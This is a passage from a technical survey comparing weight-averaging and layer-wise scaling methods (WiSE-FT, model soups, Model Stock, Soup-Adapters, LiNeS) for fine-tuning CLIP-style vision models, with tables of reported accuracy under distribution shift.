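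Averaging slightly raised ImageNet accuracy for the ordinary fine-tuned model but lowered it by 1.3 points for the BANG model trained with both techniques. The comparison between BANG and plain WiSE-FT does not show this drop. A user who mainly needs reference accuracy would do better to use the model trained with both techniques without averaging, or to try values of α above 0.5.

### A test on unfamiliar birds

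Most of this evidence concerns familiar classes in changed images. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (October 2026), Onda, Bailey and Farrell reported a small test with new classes. They fine-tuned DFN5B ViT-H/14-378, a large CLIP-style model, on photographs of 200 kinds of bird and tested it on 348 other kinds. In one task, the model had to match a photograph to the bird's name. In the other, it had to match a photograph to a list of visible attributes, such as crown colour, that left out the name.

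These are the results for the model they tuned on names alone:

| α | Tuned birds, by name (%) | New birds, by name (%) | Tuned birds, by attributes (%) | New birds, by attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8 | 82.9 | 34.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 | 36.6 | 14.6 |
| 0.50 | 91.5 | 82.3 | 36.0 | 15.1 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 71.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

Tuning had lowered the score on the names of new birds by 11 points. At α = 0.5, the averaged model recovers almost all of this loss and is still slightly better than the tuned model on the birds used for tuning. A second model, tuned on names and attributes together, follows the same pattern. Averaging at α = 0.5 raises its score on the names of new birds from 76.0% to 82.0%, and its score on new birds by attributes from 15.1% to 17.0%, above the pre-trained model's 13.9%.

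This extends the earlier results to a newer model and to labels absent from the tuning data. But Onda and colleagues used one random seed, one pre-trained model, one tuning dataset and five values of α. The recovery on new names is large enough that it would probably appear with another seed too. The differences of about a point on attributes and the exact best value of α are much less certain. Onda and colleagues use the test to show that the loss is reversible, and make no claim about WiSE-FT as a competing method.

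### What the method needs

WiSE-FT requires a pre-trained model that can already attempt the task. Most networks without a text encoder have no classifier for a new set of labels, so there is nothing to average the tuned classifier with. A user can sometimes build one. For the JFT model, Wortsman and colleagues matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by hand to its pre-training classes and took the corresponding parts of its last layer. The WILDS results show that the zero-shot classifier does not have to be good. But in Lin and colleagues' theoretical model, averaging a good network with one that has learned no invariant features can produce a worse network.

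The user also needs the complete pre-trained and fine-tuned weights. This rules out models available only through an online service, and tuned models whose exact starting version is unknown. Parts added during tuning are also a problem, because they have no pre-trained counterpart. Onda and colleagues left two of their four tuning methods out of the interpolation test because those methods add special tokens and small extra networks.

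Finally, error must not rise along the line between θ₀ and θ₁. A shared starting point makes this likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a long run at a high learning rate could plausibly move the weights too far. The α grid can be used to check this with little compute. If accuracy on held-out reference data dips below a straight line drawn between the accuracies of the two original models, averaging is damaging the network, and a shorter or gentler tuning run may be needed before WiSE-FT can help. Passing this check doesn't guarantee the same result on shifted data, which the user can test only with at least one labelled shifted set.

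## Averaging several fine-tuned models

Tuning a model well usually takes several runs with different settings, after which the user keeps the best model and deletes the others. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) instead averages the weights of the resulting models into a single network of the usual size. As with WiSE-FT, this works only if error stays low between the models' weights, so all the runs start from the same θ₀.

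### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup gives every tuned model the same share. If θ₁ to θ_k are now the weights from k separate runs, and τ₁ to τ_k their task vectors, then

θ_soup = (θ₁ + … + θ_k)/k = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τ_k)/k

One badly tuned model can spoil this average. A greedy soup leaves such models out:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out reference data and sort the models from best to worst.
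2. Start with the best model alone.
3. Go down the list. Add each model to the average if held-out accuracy stays the same or rises, and discard it otherwise.

For ImageNet, the held-out data were about 2% of the training set, around 25,000 photographs that no run trained on. The official validation set served as the test set. The greedy selection uses no images from the shifted datasets, so accuracy on those images remains a fair test of the averaged model.

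Here is an example with invented accuracies. Models A, B and C score 80.0%, 79.8% and 79.1% on the held-out data.

| Average tested | Held-out accuracy (%, invented) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80.0 | Start with A |
| A and B | 79.7 | Discard B |
| A and C | 80.6 | Keep C |

The soup is the average of A and C, although B is better than C on its own. The procedure never tries B with C, so it can miss a better combination. But it needs only five accuracy measurements here, and only 143 for 72 models, which can be combined in more than 10²¹ ways. A greedy soup can't do worse than the best single model on the held-out data, but it can on test data.

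### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 70 of the original ViT-B/32 models, plus the pre-trained model. They also tried scaling the averaged task vector, either with one factor for all layers or with LiNeS, which uses a factor that grows with depth.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Unscaled | One factor for all layers | LiNeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the single models | 77.98 | | |
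| Best single model | 80.36 | | |
| Uniform soup | 79.99 | 80.17 | 80.47 |
| Greedy soup | 81.01 | 81.01 | 81.16 |

The uniform soup is two points better than the average model but slightly worse than the best one. The greedy soup beats the best model by 0.65 points. These are all reference accuracies, so they don't show how well the soups perform on shifted data.

LiNeS also works differently here than when the aim is to prevent forgetting. Wang and colleagues fixed the intercept a at 1 and chose the slope b between 0 and 1 on validation data. The first layer therefore keeps its whole averaged update, and the last layer gets up to twice its update. This may help because differences between runs partly cancel in the average, which shortens the task vector. The greedy soup gains only 0.15 points. The standard error of a single accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs is about 0.18 points,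 although comparing two models on the same photographs is more precise.

The original paper reports shifted accuracy too, for 72 models from a random search over learning rate, run length and other settings:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model on ImageNet | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
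| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Learned soup, with separate shares for each layer | 81.37 | 50.87 |
| Average of all 72 models' outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The greedy soup, which kept five models, beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and by 2.9 points under shift. The uniform soup was the most robust, though it scored below the best single model on ImageNet. Averaging relies less on luck than keeping only the model that scores best on reference data, since the two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under shift.

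The learned soup sets each model's share by gradient descent on the held-out data. It does slightly better than the greedy soup, but it requires holding all the models in memory at once. Averaging the outputs of all 72 models gives about the same accuracy under distribution shift as the greedy soup, but takes 72 times as much compute at inference. Output averaging does improve calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), which soups did not do in Wortsman and colleagues' test with 20 models.

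Soups also outperform WiSE-FT applied to one tuned model. When Wortsman and colleagues drew the interpolation curves for their single models, both soups lay beyond all of them. Earlier experiments had suggested that such a curve might be a limit, because most settings for a given kind of data augmentation (random changes to the training images) led to roughly the same one. Interpolating between a soup and θ₀ raised shifted accuracy further, so the two methods are at least partly complementary.

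The gains are smaller for stronger models. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G/14, a much larger network pre-trained on labelled photographs, 58 times. The greedy soup averaged 14 of these models and scored 90.94% on ImageNet and 85.02% under distribution shift, compared with 90.72% and 84.38% for the single model with the best held-out accuracy.

### When averaging helps

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain these gains by splitting the expected error of an average of M models into four parts. For squared error,

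expected error = bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M + O(Δ²)

- Bias is the error that remains in the mean prediction over all possible training runs.
- Variance measures how much the predictions of single runs scatter around that mean.
- Covariance measures how far two runs deviate from the mean in the same direction.
- The last term, which they call locality, depends on Δ, the largest distance between a model's weights and the average. It covers the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs.

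Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance 0.5. The two middle terms then add up to 1 for one model, 0.75 for two, 0.6 for five and 0.525 for twenty. Adding models doesn't change the bias, and each additional model lowers the sum of the middle terms by less, never below the covariance.

Averaging should therefore help most when variance causes most of the error. Ramé and colleagues argue that this happens when the images change but their relation to the labels does not. In a simplified model of a very wide network, they show that variance grows with a measure of the distance between the training and test images. Training constrains predictions on distant images less, so they vary more between runs.

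If the relation between image and label changes, the error is mostly bias. In ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits, colour predicts the label during training, but the relation is reversed in the test data. Every run learns the same misleading cue, so averaging the models does not help. Bias also includes errors on kinds of image missing from the training data. If a model is fine-tuned on photographs, part of its error on sketches may be bias of this kind, which only better features from pre-training can reduce.

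Choosing the runs involves a trade-off, because in the formula covariance falls when the models differ, but the locality term grows when their weights are far apart. Ramé and colleagues' method, DiWA, uses runs that share a starting point and have mildly different settings. They report that it beat earlier methods on all the real-world datasets in DomainBed, a benchmark of shifted image sets.

Wortsman and colleagues' results show both sides of this trade-off. Averaging two models helped more when the angle between their task vectors was larger, and varying the learning rate, augmentation or random seed could widen that angle. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, error rose along the line between the two models' weights. Some of their text experiments used rates up to 10⁻³. On a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the best single version of the language model BERT-base and the greedy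 soup both scored 59.1, while the uniform soup scored 0.0. The greedy recipe is safer for a search over such a wide range of settings.

A common alternative explanation, that averaging finds flatter regions of the loss where small changes to the weights matter little, can be at most part of the explanation. Ramé and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks flat regions directly, generalises less well to shifted data than averaging does. The soup experiments found the same: SAM raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.3% to 79.6% but lowered shifted accuracy from 45.1% to 43.8%, while averaging two ordinary runs raised shifted accuracy to 46.5%.

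### What a soup costs

A soup needs no more compute than a single model at inference, but training the models to be averaged can take far more. Morelli and colleagues needed 18 hours per run for ViT-B/16, so 72 runs would take nearly 1,300 hours. ViT-B/32 is faster, but 72 runs would still take 72 times as long as one.

Whether this is a disadvantage of the soup depends on what the user would have done otherwise. After a large search for good settings, the models already exist and averaging them takes almost no extra compute. If the user would have trained only once, the fair comparison is with a longer single run. Wortsman and colleagues made this comparison using three models that differed only in augmentation strength. The longer run mixed the three strengths and lasted three times as many epochs.

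| Learning rate | Method | ImageNet (%) | Shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·10⁻⁵ | One run, three times as long | 78.38 | 42.18 |
| 3·10⁻⁵ | Soup of three runs | 80.24 | 47.97 |
| 10⁻⁵ | One run, three times as long | 79.59 | 46.89 |
| 10⁻⁵ | Soup of three runs | 80.08 | 49.75 |

For the same number of epochs, the soup is better on both measures, especially under shift. A small soup therefore seems a sensible use of extra compute. The table does not compare the soup with WiSE-FT, which needs only one run.

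### Model Stock: two runs and an angle

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) looked for a way to get most of the benefit of averaging from only two fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the weights of all 50 models to estimate the centre of the weights that such runs produce.

| Models averaged | Distance from the centre | ImageNet (%) | Shifted (%) |
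|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 79.72 | 46.37 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 80.24 | 47.76 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 80.35 | 48.18 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 80.47 | 48.53 |
| 50 | about 0 | 80.59 | 48.85 |

Adding the second model gives more than half of the total gain on both measures. Jang and colleagues drew weights at random around the centre and found that those closer to it were more accurate on ImageNet, which suggests that closeness to the centre matters more than the averaging itself.

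They also found that, within each layer, all the task vectors had nearly the same length and any two of them formed nearly the same angle. This makes it possible to estimate how far to move towards the centre without knowing where it is. Let the common length be 1 and let c be the cosine of the angle.

1. The product of any two task vectors, τᵢ·τⱼ, is c. The centre's task vector τ* is the average of very many of them, so τᵢ·τ* is also c.
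2. The average of two runs, τ̄ = (τ₁ + τ₂)/2, has squared length (1 + c)/2.
3. The multiple tτ̄ that lies closest to τ* has t = (τ̄·τ*)/‖τ̄‖², which gives

t = 2c/(1 + c)

Model Stock then uses the weights θ₀ + tτ̄ in that layer. At an angle of 60°, c is 0.5 and t is 0.67, so the layer keeps two thirds of the averaged update. At 30°, it keeps 93%. Changes that two runs share are probably needed to fit the data, but when the runs disagree, much of the change is probably noise, so Model Stock moves the layer back towards its pre-trained weights. For N runs, t = Nc/(1 + (N − 1)c), which approaches 1 as N grows.

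In effect, Model Stock applies WiSE-FT to a two-model soup with a separate mixing coefficient for each layer, and it needs no validation data to set the coefficients. Bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its outputs, had much smaller angles than the other weights, so Model Stock keeps more of their update.

Jang and colleagues report that two runs combined this way beat soups built from 48 runs on ViT-B/32, with 24 times less training. For ViT-L/14 they report 87.8% on ImageNet and an average of 74.9% on the five shifted sets. The derivation is less certain when the runs differ in more than their seeds, because their task vectors may then have different lengths. The method is also designed to approximate the centre of the tuned models, which need not be the most robust point. In the WiSE-FT results for ViT-L/14@336px, accuracy on shifted data peaked closer to θ₀ than ImageNet accuracy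 did, so a user who cares mainly about shifted data might do better with a smaller t.

### Averaging small adapters

Making each run smaller also saves compute. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) leaves CLIP frozen and trains several adapters, small two-layer networks that correct its image features, each with its own random settings. For an image with features x, the corrected features are x + r·a, rescaled to length 1, where a is the average of the adapters' outputs. The residual ratio r controls the strength of the correction, much as α does in WiSE-FT.

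Adapter j computes W₂ʲσ(W₁ʲx + b₁ʲ) + b₂ʲ, where σ is a fixed non-linear function. Several adapters can be combined into one wider adapter by stacking the matrices W₁ʲ on top of one another and placing the matrices W₂ʲ, each divided by the number of adapters, side by side. With the b₁ʲ stacked and the b₂ʲ averaged, the wider adapter's output exactly equals the average of the individual outputs, and it is still small compared with CLIP. A soup, which averages the weights of whole networks, only approximates the average of their outputs.

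With four training images per ImageNet class, six adapters and r = 0.6, ViT-L/14@336px scored as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | Pre-trained | Mean of the single adapters | Soup-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.53 | 77.49 | 78.65 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.92 | 71.25 | 72.40 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.98 | 59.46 | 60.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.48 | 75.32 | 76.49 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.03 | 87.49 | 88.50 |

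The combined adapter scores about one point higher than the average single adapter on every set, but on the last three it recovers only part of the accuracy lost in adaptation. The pattern is the same for three smaller CLIP models, except that ViT-B/16 slightly exceeds its pre-trained accuracy on ImageNet Sketch. The method suits users with too few labelled images to spare a validation set for choosing settings. It does not replace full tuning when more data are available.

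### A different mix for each input

All the methods so far use the same weights for every image, but the best mix depends on the image. In the WiSE-FT results for ViT-L/14@336px, α = 0.25 was better than 0.75 on ImageNet-A and worse on ImageNet. Methods such as DaWin therefore choose the mix separately for each image. With one tuned model, the weights for image x are θ₀ + α(x)τ.

Choosing α(x) is hard without knowing the right answer. One option is to weight each model in proportion to its confidence. If the pre-trained model gives its top class 90% and the tuned model gives its own 60%, the tuned model's weight is α = 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.4. But this rule depends on the confidences being reliable. Lin and colleagues found that tuned CLIP is overconfident, so the rule could favour the tuned model on the images where it does badly.

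Choosing α(x) for each input also takes more inference compute than a fixed soup, because it requires a pass through each of the two models to measure their confidence and a third through the mixed network. Averaging the two models' outputs with the same α(x) requires only the first two passes. A per-input weight method should therefore have to beat this output averaging as well as WiSE-FT with a fixed α.

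## Scaling the fine-tuning update layer by layer

WiSE-FT shrinks the whole task vector evenly, while LiNeS shrinks it most in the shallow layers. Wang and colleagues developed LiNeS mainly to stop fine-tuned models from forgetting other tasks.

### From the premise to the formula

The method builds on an old observation that shallow layers of image networks, those nearest the input, tend to respond to edges, colours and textures, which almost every visual task needs, while deeper layers respond to features that separate the classes of a particular task. Wang and colleagues therefore hypothesise that the changes fine-tuning makes to shallow layers should add little to accuracy on the tuned task. These changes should also cause most of the forgetting, because every later layer uses the features they distort.

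If both hypotheses hold, an edit should undo much of the update in the first layer and little of it in the last. A straight line between the two is the simplest schedule. For layer l of L, LiNeS multiplies that layer's part of the task vector by

a + b(l − 1)/(L − 1)

and adds the result to θ₀. The first layer's factor is a and the last layer's is a + b. A "layer" here is a whole transformer block, so all the weights in a block share one factor.

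With 12 blocks and a = b = 0.5, the factor rises by about 0.045 per block, from 0.50 in the first to 1.00 in the last. In the seventh block it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 6/11 ≈ 0.77. A weight that went from 0.20 to 0.28 during tuning becomes 0.24 if it is in the first block, becomes 0.262 in the seventh, and stays at 0.28 in the last.

Several familiar models are special cases of LiNeS. Setting a = b = 0 gives the pre-trained model, and a = 1 with b = 0 gives the fine-tuned one. With b = 0 and a between 0 and 1, LiNeS is WiSE-FT with α = a. Applying WiSE-FT after LiNeS multiplies every factor by α, which is the same as running LiNeS with the settings αa and αb. The combination therefore has three settings but only two degrees of freedom.

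LiNeS can reduce accuracy on the tuned task. During tuning, the deep layers adapted to the outputs of the tuned shallow layers, but LiNeS gives them inputs closer to the pre-trained outputs. Accuracy is preserved only if this mismatch is small, and that has to be measured.

### What to check in the code

Wang and colleagues' paper includes a short Python version of LiNeS. It searches each parameter's name for a pattern such as ".layer3.", which identifies the block, and applies that block's factor. Parameters whose names match no pattern get the factor a.

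A factor of a is the natural choice for parameters below the first block, such as those that turn image patches into lists of numbers. But the code also uses a for the final normalisation, the projection into CLIP's shared image-text space and any tuned classifier, which all lie above the last block, where depth would suggest a + b. With a = b = 0.5, a tuned classifier keeps only half its update, while the block just below it keeps all of its update. This may be harmless or even useful, since WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 also halves the classifier's update, but the paper's ablations don't test it separately.

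Someone adapting the code to another model should check four things:

1. The pattern has to match the model's own parameter names. OpenAI's CLIP code calls its first block "resblocks.0", which the printed pattern would miss. Every parameter would then get a, and the result would be plain WiSE-FT, with no error message.
2. The number of blocks has to be right. The default is 12, but the image network of ViT-L/14 has 24. With the default and a = b = 0.5, block 12 would get a factor of 1.00 and blocks 13 to 24 would get 0.50, so the deepest layers would lose half their update.
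3. CLIP's text network has numbered blocks too. If the tuning run changed them, the user has to decide whether to scale them, and should count their depth separately.
4. A classifier added for tuning has no pre-trained counterpart. The example code loops over the parameters of θ₀, so it would leave such a classifier out of the task vector. It has to keep its tuned weights in full.

The usual tests at the two endpoints (a = b = 0 and a = 1, b = 0) do not catch a failed name match, because every parameter gets the same factor there whether or not its name matches. Testing a = 0, b = 1 is more informative, since the output is exactly the pre-trained model if no names match. Printing each parameter's name next to its factor would also reveal most mistakes.

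### The eight-task experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on their eight tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 models. The tasks cover car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and two sets of satellite or aerial images. They set a = γ and b = 1 − γ, so that the last block kept its full update, and lowered γ step by step from 1.

Accuracy on the tuned task hardly changed, even when the shallow layers had lost most of their update. Accuracy on the seven control tasks rose towards the pre-trained level. With γ chosen for each model on validation data, the test results were as follows:

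| Accuracy (%) | Tuned task | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 90.5 | 38.0 |
| Fine-tuned, then LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |

LiNeS recovered 10.0 points of the 10.3-point drop that fine-tuning caused on the control tasks, and lost 0.2 of the 42.2 points gained on the tuned task. The result also held on a larger benchmark of 20 tasks, where the edited models kept on average 99.8% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the tuned task and 97.9% of the pre-trained model's accuracy on the other 19.

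Wang and colleagues also tested the reverse schedule, which scales down the deep layers, with a factor of 1 for the first block and γ for the last. Accuracy on the tuned task dropped significantly, and accuracy on the control tasks was lower than with the original schedule. Both schedules have the same average factor, (1 + γ)/2, for any γ, so the difference must come from which blocks are scaled down most. The size of the updates could still partly explain it, because the same factor removes more from a block whose weights changed more during tuning.

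Two training runs by Wang and colleagues further test the premise. When they froze the first half of the blocks during tuning, the model still reached 90.4% on the tuned task, which supports the first hypothesis. Tuning only the last block still lowered accuracy on the control tasks to 46.6%, so changes to deep layers can also cause some forgetting, although much less than full tuning does.

The forgetting experiment doesn't compare LiNeS with a single factor for all layers, so it doesn't show how much of the recovery WiSE-FT would have achieved. Wang and colleagues made that comparison in a different setting, when they merged the eight tuned models into one network for all the tasks. Task arithmetic, the simplest way to merge them, adds the eight task vectors and multiplies the sum by one factor. The merged model averaged 69.7% over the eight tasks with one factor and 74.2% with LiNeS. Each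 version had one number to choose on validation data, because Wang and colleagues fixed a at one divided by the number of tasks, or 0.125. They chose 0.3 for b, so the factors rose from 0.125 to 0.425.

In a grid search over a and b, the best point had both values above zero for all three merging methods tested, so a schedule that rises with depth beat a flat one. This is good evidence that depth matters when several updates conflict in the same weights. A single tuned model has no such conflict, so its best schedule could be different.

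### Other schedules, networks and ranks

Wang and colleagues also tried two nonlinear ways to get from a to a + b. They replaced the fraction (l − 1)/(L − 1) with its square root, which keeps more of the update in the lower and middle blocks, and with its square, which keeps less. The first three columns below give the factors for a = b = 0.5 in a 12-block network. The other three give the accuracy of ViT-B/32 models merged by task arithmetic with other values of a and b.

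| Schedule | Block 4 | Block 7 | Block 10 | 8 tasks (%) | 14 tasks (%) | 20 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 73.9 | 67.5 | 62.4 |
| Linear | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 63.4 |
| Quadratic | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 64.6 |

The square-root schedule did worse than the linear one in every case and with all three merging methods. The quadratic schedule was best for 20 tasks with every method, perhaps because adding tasks increases interference in the shallow layers. Wang and colleagues kept the linear schedule because it is simpler and the differences were small. They compared the schedules only on merged models, so the best schedule for preventing forgetting in a single model remains unknown.

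LiNeS also worked on ConvNeXt, an image network built from convolutions instead of transformer blocks. It greatly improved accuracy on the control tasks while preserving most of the accuracy on the tuned task. When ConvNeXt models were merged with task arithmetic, LiNeS raised accuracy from 77.9% to 79.0%. The gain was smaller than the 4.5 points on ViT-B/32, but the ConvNeXt models started from a higher accuracy.

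The last ablation used LoRA, which trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each pre-trained matrix W₀ and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. The rank r is the width of the narrow matrices, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The layer's task vector is the product BA, so multiplying either B or A by the LiNeS factor scales it correctly, while multiplying both would apply the square of the factor.

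| ViT-B/32, accuracy (%) | Tuned task, before LiNeS | Tuned task, after | Control tasks, before | Control tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 16 | 84.4 | 84.3 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| LoRA, r = 32 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 42.8 | 46.7 |
| LoRA, r = 64 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| LoRA, r = 128 | 87.5 | 87.2 | 41.6 | 46.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 90.5 | 90.3 | 38.0 | 48.0 |

LoRA forgets less than full tuning but also learns less, whereas full tuning is better on both measures once LiNeS is applied to each. LoRA therefore loses its advantage in limiting forgetting, though it still saves memory. At rank 16, LiNeS recovers 2.5 of the 4.1 points lost with LoRA, or 61%, compared with 97% of the loss after full tuning. This may be because more of LoRA's forgetting comes from the deep layers, which LiNeS leaves mostly unchanged.

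### Do shallow layers hold more general features?

Several recent studies have tested the premise without editing any weights. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on each layer's output (linear probing), and compare the classifiers' accuracies.

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) took networks that other researchers had trained on the reference data and trained new classifiers on the outputs of individual layers. They used reference data for this too, then tested the classifiers under shift. On three datasets where some groups are rare in training, they measured accuracy on the group where it was lowest. A classifier on an earlier layer scored higher than one on the penultimate layer, the usual choice, with 87.1% against 79.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% against 56.0% on CelebA, and 46.0% against 20.8% on MultiCelebA.

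They also measured, at each layer, how far test images lay from training images of the same group, relative to the distances among the training images. For rare groups, the layer just below the classifier separated training and test images more than the intermediate layers did. This fits the idea that deep layers specialise in the training data.

The advantage was much smaller on the shifts that most CLIP studies use, at 0.91 points on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R. Uselis and Oh also used labelled shifted data to choose the best layer, which varied between datasets, so a user without such data would gain less.

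Tuning itself appears to make the deep layers more specialised. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, 2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters before and after tuning it on each dataset. When the dataset differed strongly from the pre-training images, the final layers did worse than intermediate ones before tuning, but the final layers did best after tuning. This supports the claim that deep layers carry the task features. However, "out of distribution" has a different meaning in this experiment, where the shift is between the pre-training data and the tuning data.

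The premise has limits, according to a much larger study of 15 vision models and 18 datasets, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026). For classifiers trained on clean photographs and tested on corrupted copies, the best depth became shallower as the corruption grew stronger. But across all 270 pairs of model and dataset, the best location was most often in the final layer. Choosing the best location also helped less with more pre-training. It removed 15.7% of the errors of the least extensively pre-trained model family and 7.6% of those of the most extensively pre-trained one.

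In that study, choosing the best component within the final layer's transformer block usually helped more than choosing the best layer. LiNeS gives every weight in a block the same factor, whichever component it belongs to. Jang and colleagues found that bias terms should keep a larger share of their update than other weights, which also suggests that factors within a block should differ.

All three studies measure where useful features are, not which updates do harm. If anything, they suggest that LiNeS has a weakness on shifted data. Undoing the shallow updates doesn't fix deep layers that have become too specialised, because the last block keeps its full update whenever a + b = 1. This hardly mattered on control tasks, where LiNeS recovered almost all of the lost performance. It may matter more on sketches of familiar classes, where it could help to shrink the deep updates as well, as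 Wang and colleagues do when they add WiSE-FT.

The evidence from language models for a rule based on depth is mixed. *SCALE* (2025) enlarged pre-trained language models with new weights and found that forgetting rose steeply as fewer of the lower layers kept their original function. But forgetting also grew almost in proportion to the size of the new weights, so part of the effect may come from the amount of change rather than its location. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), the most complex updates were in early layers for judging whether one scientific statement follows from another, in middle to late layers for translation, and in nearly all layers for mathematical word problems. For the first task, LiNeS would shrink the most complex updates, although complex updates are not necessarily useful.

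### Learning the factors instead

If the best factors depend on the task, a user could learn them from data. AdaMerging and aTLAS, two merging methods from 2024, do this with a separate coefficient for each layer and each task. With T tasks, layer l of the merged model is

θ₀⁽ˡ⁾ + c₁⁽ˡ⁾τ₁⁽ˡ⁾ + … + c_T⁽ˡ⁾τ_T⁽ˡ⁾

where τ₁ to τ_T are the task vectors and gradient descent sets the coefficients c. For eight tasks and 12 blocks, that makes at least 96 coefficients, compared with two settings for LiNeS.

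AdaMerging minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled test images, while aTLAS minimises cross-entropy on labelled validation images. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the class probabilities p, is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class, so AdaMerging favours coefficients that make the merged model confident. It needs images from the test distribution, and confidence is an unreliable guide for tuned CLIP models, which Lin and colleagues found to be overconfident under shift.

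Wang and colleagues compared the learned coefficients with their own for the eight-task merge. They averaged the learned values over tasks and plotted them by block, separately for the attention weights and the other linear layers. The LiNeS schedule was very close to both. Neither learned method is designed to give deep layers larger coefficients, so this match is probably the best independent support for a factor that rises with depth.

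However, this result supports the pattern only on average. Averaging over eight tasks hides any task whose best coefficients follow another pattern, and the results on language models give reason to expect such tasks. The comparison also concerns merging, where small factors in the shallow layers stop the tasks from interfering with one another, so it does not show which coefficients would be best for a single fine-tuned model on shifted images.

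Learning the coefficients also takes a lot of memory and compute. Both methods hold the pre-trained model and all the task vectors in memory (nine sets of weights for eight tasks) and train for several epochs. LiNeS gets a similar schedule by setting one or two numbers using a few accuracy measurements. With a single fine-tuned model and little data, the extra coefficients would probably overfit the validation images more than they would improve the result.

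### When a larger update works better

In *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification*, Tan, Pan and colleagues (2025) found cases where fine-tuning had not moved the weights far enough. LiNeS and WiSE-FT are both based on the opposite assumption, that fine-tuning has moved the weights too far.

They tuned only the classifier and the layer-normalisation parameters. Layer normalisation standardises the numbers that pass through a network, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. After tuning, they multiplied the change in all the learned scales by a single factor. (One of their equations applies the factor to the tuned scale itself. The change is the more plausible reading, since multiplying every scale by 0.2 or 2 would disrupt the whole network.)

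The factor is meant to correct for a small tuning sample. Tan and colleagues compare the distance from the pre-training data to the tuning sample with the distance from the pre-training data to the full target data. If the tuning sample is closer, the model has to move further than the sample indicates, and the update should be larger.

In one test they tuned CLIP on clip art, infographics and quick doodles, then tested it on photographs, paintings and sketches:

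| Share of the labelled data used for tuning | Best factor | Shifted accuracy before rescaling (%) | Shifted accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 61.29 | 62.16 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 62.23 | 62.48 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 67.29 | 67.77 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 67.02 | 67.07 |

Every factor is above 1, and the largest gain came with the least data. But Tan and colleagues chose the factors using test data, and the average gain was only 0.4 points, or 0.03 points when they swapped the two groups of styles. In some other experiments, the best factor was far below 1. It was mostly 0.2 or 0.3 when they tuned DINOv2 on scenes and textures included in its pre-training data.

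These results don't contradict the eight-task experiment, because the tuning runs were very different. Wang and colleagues trained every weight of the image network, so their update could easily overshoot. Tan and colleagues trained a small fraction of the weights, sometimes on very few images. They also found that which normalisation layers most needed tuning varied between models, which gives little support to a fixed rule based on depth.

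The LiNeS formula allows scaling factors above 1, and Wang and colleagues used such factors for model soups. A search over a and b should therefore include values where a + b exceeds 1 if the fine-tuning run changed few weights or used few images.

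## How layer-wise scaling has been tested on shifted datasets

Wang and colleagues mostly tested LiNeS by measuring accuracy on other tasks. They tested it on distribution-shifted images of the classes used in fine-tuning only with models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and in those tests they applied LiNeS before WiSE-FT.

### The ImageNet experiment

The main experiment involved no new training. Wang and colleagues took the 70 ViT-B/32 models from the soup experiments and treated every one the same way:

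1. They computed the task vector and applied LiNeS with a = b = 0.5.
2. They applied WiSE-FT to the edited model, with α between 0 and 1.
3. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on its five shifted sets.

They also ran plain WiSE-FT on the same models, averaged the results over all 70, and drew the two curves for each shifted set.

With both edits, the factor for block l of L is

α · [0.5 + 0.5(l − 1)/(L − 1)]

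| α after LiNeS | First block | Last block | Mean of the 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

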